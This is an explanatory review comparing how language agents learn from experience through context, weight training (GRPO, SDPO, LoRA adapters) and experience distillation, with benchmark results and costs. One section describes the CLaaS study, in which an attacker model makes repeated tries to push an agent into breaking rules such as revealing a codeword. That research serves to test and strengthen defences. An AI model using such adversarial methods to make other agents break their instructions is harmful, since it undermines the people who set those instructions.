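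The best models scored 0.51 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in March, 7.78 percent in early July and 30.16 percent by the end of July. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. By November 20, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent.

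These scores depend heavily on what stays in the context. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the scores below for the three newer models, as published on December 4. The higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which gives all four models' scores with reasoning kept.

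| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but Sol completed all six levels once it kept its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues also left Sol's weights unchanged, but had it write the rules of each game as a program and test them against what had happened. This raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 95.4 percent. They reran the low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result.

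This doesn't necessarily conflict with LaMer, where short notes beat the full record, because LaMer's records listed moves and their results, while the larger models kept the reasoning that had led to their moves. The larger models also played longer games, in which a note that omits one rule can spoil many later levels. Astra's own notes were already dense, with a shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned moves.

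ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden and argues that models therefore can't memorise the solutions. Models could still have practised on similar puzzles. The games share one format, follow fixed rules and draw on basic ideas such as objects and movement. Familiar ideas can also mislead models. In May, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by the two models and found that one common mistake was treating a new game like one from the training data.

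Text pretraining and skill at static puzzles are not enough for these games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent in October on ARC-AGI-2, where the model infers a rule from worked examples, but only 5.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to produce the examples itself by acting. Astra can clearly do both, but we can't tell from its scores whether that ability came from training across attempts, practice on games, or general training in long reasoning.

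## Context, weights or both in deployed language agents

LaMer's agents get three attempts at a task and then start afresh on the next one. A deployed agent often works in the same environment for longer. It may fix bugs in one code repository for months, so what it learns about the code today can save it time next week. It can keep this experience in its context, its weights or both. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues compared these options under the same conditions, using Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights.

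### A stream of related tasks

The researchers built four "worlds", each a set of tasks that share an environment. In one, the agent fixes bugs in xarray, a Python library (22 tasks). In another, it writes code that operates a simulated person's apps, mainly the file system (21 tasks). In the third, it measures temperatures and melting points in a text-based laboratory (22 tasks), and in the last, it repairs faulty queries to a financial database (44 tasks). The agent works through each world's tasks one after another, and the researchers repeated this with five random orders.

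For each task, the agent first makes 16 attempts in parallel, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Its score for the task is the share that succeed. The agent adapts only after these attempts, then makes one or two more rounds of attempts at the same task, which provide experience but don't count toward the score. If an agent succeeds in 4 of its first 16 attempts and, after adapting, in 12 of the next 16, its score for that task is 25 percent. The score therefore measures only what the agent learned from earlier tasks.

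The agent adapts in context using records of its earlier attempts in its prompt, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. Each record includes every action, every response from the environment and the final verdict, with nothing summarised or rewritten. Mirtaheri and colleagues varied whether the agent kept the best attempt from each round, even if it failed, or at most one successful attempt per task. They also varied whether it dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones once the space was full.

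To adapt its weights, the agent trains a small *adapter* and leaves the original model unchanged. The usual type, LoRA, adds a correction to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With the width of 32 used here, $B$ and $A$ hold about 262,000, or 1.6 percent of that number. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. In one version, GRPO trains the adapter after every round, using each attempt's reward minus the average reward in its round.

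### A teacher that has read the feedback

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage and learns nothing from a round in which all attempts fail. The other training method in the comparison, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), avoids both problems. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model as student and teacher. The student attempts the task. The teacher's prompt also includes either a successful attempt at the same task or feedback such as an error message.

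The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. It goes through the student's answer and computes how likely each possible next token is, given what it now knows. The advantage of a token $y$ at position $t$ is

$$A_t(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the task, $f$ is the additional information and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point.

In an example from the SDPO paper, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and it writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher differs from the student mainly in giving the "+ 1" a lower probability. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.1, its advantage is about −2.1. Where the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero, so the update concentrates on the mistake.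 After enough training, the student should act as if the feedback were in its prompt. SDPO thus uses in-context adaptation to determine how the weights should change.

In the original tests on programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO. The method depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO was slight with smaller Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

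### What each route added

The table shows success rates in percent. The rows with context use the policy that did best, which keeps one success per task and stops adding records when the space is full.

| What adapts | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, with SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, with GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
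| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone gained 20.6 points, two and a half times as much as GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained only another 2.2 points, and more than half of that came from one of the five task orders, where the mean rose by 6.7 points. In the other four, the change ranged from −0.6 to 2.5 points.

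The results with the other context policies are better evidence that GRPO helps. GRPO raised the mean under all four policies. With the weakest policy it added 6.3 points, and success rose in all 20 combinations of world and task order. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger worlds, though Mirtaheri and colleagues tried only one order in each. GRPO therefore seems to help most when the context is less well chosen. SDPO raised the mean under two policies and lowered it under the other two.

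The comparison between GRPO and SDPO is not quite even. For each task, GRPO had 32 attempts and took eight gradient steps, while SDPO had 48 attempts and took three. Over 22 tasks, GRPO took 176 steps and SDPO took 66, at the same learning rate.

Even a small amount of context improved results. Records from xarray are long, so an agent that kept the best attempt from every round filled its context after about four tasks. By the last task, its context covered only about 3 of the 21 earlier ones. It still solved 35.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 13.4 percent without adaptation.

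### Fewer searches and fewer checks

According to records of the agents' actions, the gain came from less exploration. With past attempts in context, agents searched the xarray code and surveyed the laboratory less often, and they almost stopped looking up how the apps work. They also took fewer turns and ran out of time less often. In one laboratory task, the agent with context looked around about twice per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent trained with GRPO alone looked around five times per attempt and succeeded in 5 of 16.

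But the agents with context also skipped steps they still needed. In the database world, they increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any queries first. They didn't need to look up the database's layout again, because it stays the same from task to task. But they did need to test the new query, because records of earlier tasks can't show whether it returns the right rows. Context raised the number of both correct and wrong submissions in this world.

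Adding GRPO brought many of these checks back, while searches for familiar information stayed rare. In the database world, agents with both context and GRPO at first made fewer and fewer queries, then returned almost to the level of the unadapted model. In the xarray world, they more often ran the same test before and after changing the code. In one app task, the agent had to split a \$119 electricity bill among four people. An agent with context alone requested \$31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. An agent with context and GRPO worked out the correct share of \$29.75, then read back its requests before submitting.

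GRPO can have this effect because it compares attempts that share the same context. Suppose eight of 16 attempts include a check, and six of these succeed, compared with four of the other eight. The average reward is 0.625, so attempts with a check have an average advantage of 0.125 and the others −0.125. The update therefore makes checking more likely. If all 16 attempts skip the check, GRPO has no examples of checking to reward.

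It is less clear whether the restored checks caused the higher scores. On the electricity bill task, the agent with context and GRPO succeeded in all 16 attempts but inspected the result in only seven. In one database task, the agent with context and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and succeeded twice, while the agent with context and SDPO never ran one and succeeded six times. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest forcing or suppressing the checks to find out how much they contribute.

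They also tested the finished agents with either the memory or the adapter removed. On the xarray tasks, which it had by then practised, one agent solved 43.8 percent with both, 32.1 percent with only the adapter, and 23.6 percent with only the memory. In the app world, agents that lost their memory but kept their adapter did worse than the original model. The adapter had evidently learned to act with the memory present, so an operator can't assume that clearing an agent's context is harmless.

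### An attacker that adapts

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) reached nearly the opposite result. It tested whether an agent keeps following its instructions while another model tries to make it break them. The instructions combine several rules, such as never revealing a codeword and always answering in formal English. The attacker has up to three tries per scenario and learns the result of each. It succeeds if the agent breaks any rule in any reply. Without adaptation, Qwen3-8B followed all its rules in 54.3 percent of scenarios when the attacker had one try and in 27.2 percent when it had three.

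The agent went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Each scenario happened only once, which ruled out GRPO because it compares several attempts at the same task. Fallah and colleagues instead used SDPO and two policy gradient methods, including PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network. All three methods trained an adapter. The version that adapted in context received feedback on earlier scenarios in its prompt.

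| Method | Later, unseen scenarios | All scenarios at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% | – |
| Context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

Forgetting is the average drop from the agent's best score on an earlier group to its final score on that group. The final scores are higher partly because they include scenarios the agent had trained on. The scores on unseen scenarios are closer to what Mirtaheri and colleagues measured. On unseen scenarios, PPO scored about 10 points above the unadapted model, and GRPO gained 8 points in the other study, so the policy-gradient methods performed similarly in both. The results differed much more for the other two methods. Adapting through context gained 21 points in one study and almost nothing in the other, while SDPO lost 2 points in one and gained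 34 in the other.

### Prompts that fit only the latest stage

Harrington, Saxena and colleagues compared eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), again with Qwen3-8B in most tests. Their agents trained in stages of about 500 examples each, with either the subject or the facts changing between stages. One method, GEPA, adapts in context by rewriting the prompt. A language model criticises the agent's attempts and proposes changes to the instructions, and GEPA keeps the versions that score best.

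In one test, the stages were using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering questions about biology. GEPA gained almost 40 points on finance during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. It scores new prompts only on the current stage, so a prompt isn't penalized for dropping instructions that an earlier stage needed. Part of the loss may also be superficial, because each subject requires its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

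In another test, the agents read annual company reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They trained on one year after another and were tested on later years. GEPA and GRPO both got worse on later years. GRPO probably did so because the reward is noisy. A share price can fall after an excellent report, and GRPO then makes the sensible answer less likely. SDFT, the best method on later years, trains the model on new examples while keeping it close to its own earlier version. Its accuracy rose to about 62 percent, but with only 50 test reports per year, guessing would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time.

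GRPO did better at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia, a task where the correct answer is usually clear. In the first version of this test, some methods also seemed to damage the model's knowledge of facts that had not changed. Harrington and colleagues then removed edits that altered only wording or format, and gave credit for partly correct answers. With the cleaned data, SDFT no longer damaged that knowledge.

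Harrington and colleagues' results for "SDPO" are not evidence about the method in the other two studies, which only shares the name. They describe their SDPO as a sequential form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it prefers the better one. The SDPO of Hübotter and colleagues compares the model's predictions with and without feedback, and uses no such pairs.

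### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that the agents had to learn different kinds of things. Tasks in the same repository or database share facts, which an agent can read from an old record. In the adversarial scenarios the rules change every time, and what carries over is the disposition to put the instructions above whatever the user writes. Records of old attacks are little help against the next one, but training can strengthen this disposition.

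This explanation fits the main results, but two other findings complicate it. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave agents the memory from a different world, success in the xarray world rose whichever world the memory came from. Context can apparently convey a way of working as well as facts. A record of someone measuring a liquid's temperature contains no facts about xarray, but it may have helped by showing the agent how to finish a task, since many of the unadapted model's attempts in the xarray world ran out of turns.

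The second finding comes from *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which adapted agents to individual people. Each person worked with an agent on 20 abstracts or 20 charts and corrected its drafts. Some agents kept written notes on the person's preferences, while others had an adapter trained with DPO to prefer the final version over the first draft. On abstracts, the share of the person's criteria that the agent met without help rose by 3.7 points with either method. On charts, it rose by 9.9 points with notes and 12.1 with training. The two methods had different users, five per method for each type of task, so small differences between them mean little. Notes and training also taught the agents largely the same things, including a preference for plain wording, which is a disposition that a written note was enough to convey.

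The studies also put different things into the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues replayed whole attempts, and their best policy replayed only successful ones. Fallah and colleagues stored the attacker's messages, the verdicts and some feedback, but not the agent's own replies, so the agent never saw an example of a good reply. Its prompt could hold up to 20,000 tokens of mostly old attacks. Their study is therefore a much weaker test of context than that of Mirtaheri and colleagues. Rewriting experience as text isn't harmful in itself, because the notes of Wang and colleagues worked. Harrington and colleagues also had an agent keep a playbook of advice while it carried out chains of actions in an email program. With the playbook, a larger model completed 46.5 percent of three-step chains, up from 32.4 percent.

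For SDPO, the feedback probably matters most. In the adversarial test, an agent that broke a rule was told that the user's message was an attack and that the instructions take priority, which is useful advice in every later scenario. In the xarray world, the feedback was only the number of tests passed, so if no attempt succeeded, the teacher had hardly more information than the student. The amount of training also differed. Fallah and colleagues used each saved attempt for up to 50 updates. When they removed each attempt after a single update, SDPO's final score was 45.3 percent instead of 75.2. Mirtaheri and colleagues took only one SDPO step on each round of attempts.

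Stream length can't explain SDPO's success, because SDPO already transferred well after the first 20 scenarios, about as many as in the shortest stream of the other study. Length may still matter when comparing context with GRPO, because GRPO alone caught up with context only in the database world, which had twice as many tasks as the others. Model size can't explain the disagreement either, since the models had 8 and 9 billion weights. With larger models, either context or weight updates might gain more, because larger models tend to make better use of both old records and feedback.

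### Moving experience from context into weights

An agent could also learn quickly in context first and then transfer what it learned to its weights. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, call this *experience distillation*. The agent tries a task several times, with its earlier tries in context. A teacher, the same model with this experience in its prompt, then revisits each recorded step and decides what it would do now. The student sees only the history up to that step and learns to make the same decision as the teacher.

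Suppose an agent in a text adventure enters a cellar without a light and dies, then finds a lamp on its second try. The teacher is given the start of the first try again, along with information about the lamp, and chooses to fetch it. The student learns to fetch the lamp without being given any information about the cellar. The game doesn't have to run again, because the next recorded step supplies the next situation.

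Gou and colleagues tested this on 749 software tasks, scored by success rate, and six text adventures, scored on a normalised scale.

| Method | Software tasks | Text adventures |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Training on the recorded actions | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Distillation kept 64.8 percent of the gain from context on the software tasks (46.1 of 71.1 points) and 93.4 percent in the games. Training directly on the recorded actions achieved almost nothing, probably because the records contain the agent's mistakes as well as its discoveries. PPO reached only 17.7 percent on the software tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts, and GRPO reached 29.9 in the games with 57 times as many.

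These tests used the same tasks that the experience came from. The agent with the record in context had already seen attempts at the task it was tested on, often including a successful one, so much of the gain is recall of a solution. On 494 other software tasks, distillation raised the success rate from 4.6 to 8.8 percent, a far smaller gain than on familiar tasks.

Gou and colleagues also tried a variant that resembles SDPO, in which the student acts and the teacher judges its choices. In two games, this variant kept only 9.1 and 0.4 percent of the gain from context, compared with 96.7 and 98.4 percent for the standard method. They suspect that a student without the experience rarely makes good decisions for the teacher to reinforce. The same problem may have limited SDPO on the harder xarray tasks, where few attempts succeed. In the adversarial test, by contrast, the untrained model already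 resisted about half of single attacks, so it often produced the behaviour it had to learn.

The process can be repeated. In the six text adventures, the agent made four tries at each game, distilled them, cleared its context and started again. Its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 over five cycles (20 tries per game).

### Forgetting, space and computing cost

Changing the weights can damage abilities that the training doesn't exercise. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on programming problems and found that its average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 percent to 42.4 percent with SDPO and 41.8 percent with GRPO. These losses are small, but they come from a single round of training, while a deployed agent might keep updating for months. If the training changes only an adapter, the operator can remove it to return to the original model.

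A model can also lose its ability to learn. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on fact checking, then on predicting program output, then on physics, for 200 steps each. With reinforcement learning alone, the model gained 2.6 points on the second task. When GEPA also rewrote the prompts regularly during training, it gained 21.3. Tiwari and colleagues argue that the prompts hold the task-specific information, so the weights need to change less. At equal reward, the output probabilities of models trained this way had indeed shifted up to 70 percent less from the original model's.

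An agent that relies on its context can also forget. In the adversarial test, such an agent lost twice as many points on earlier scenarios as the agent trained with SDPO. One reason is that context space is limited, so new records replace old ones. In the database world of Mirtaheri and colleagues, an agent that kept the best attempt from every round had only 15 to 19 of the 43 earlier tasks in its context when it reached the last task, depending on which records it discarded.

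A long context also adds computation to every task. The trained agents of Wang and colleagues processed 63 percent fewer input tokens than the agents with notes when writing abstracts, and 88 percent fewer when making charts. Their outputs were also shorter. But training takes computation too. For the software tasks, Gou and colleagues' teacher model generated about 172 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the experience contained. The adapter in the adversarial test took less computation to train, with each gradient step lasting 5 to 10 seconds on a second graphics processor, while the agent took 30 to 60 seconds per scenario.

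For many real jobs, the number of attempts is the tighter limit. Mirtaheri and colleagues could give GRPO 32 attempts at each task. Their context policies also benefited from repeated attempts, because they could store the best of 16. A programming agent can work on 16 copies of a repository, but an agent that sends real payment requests to roommates gets only one attempt, because the roommates see whatever it sends.
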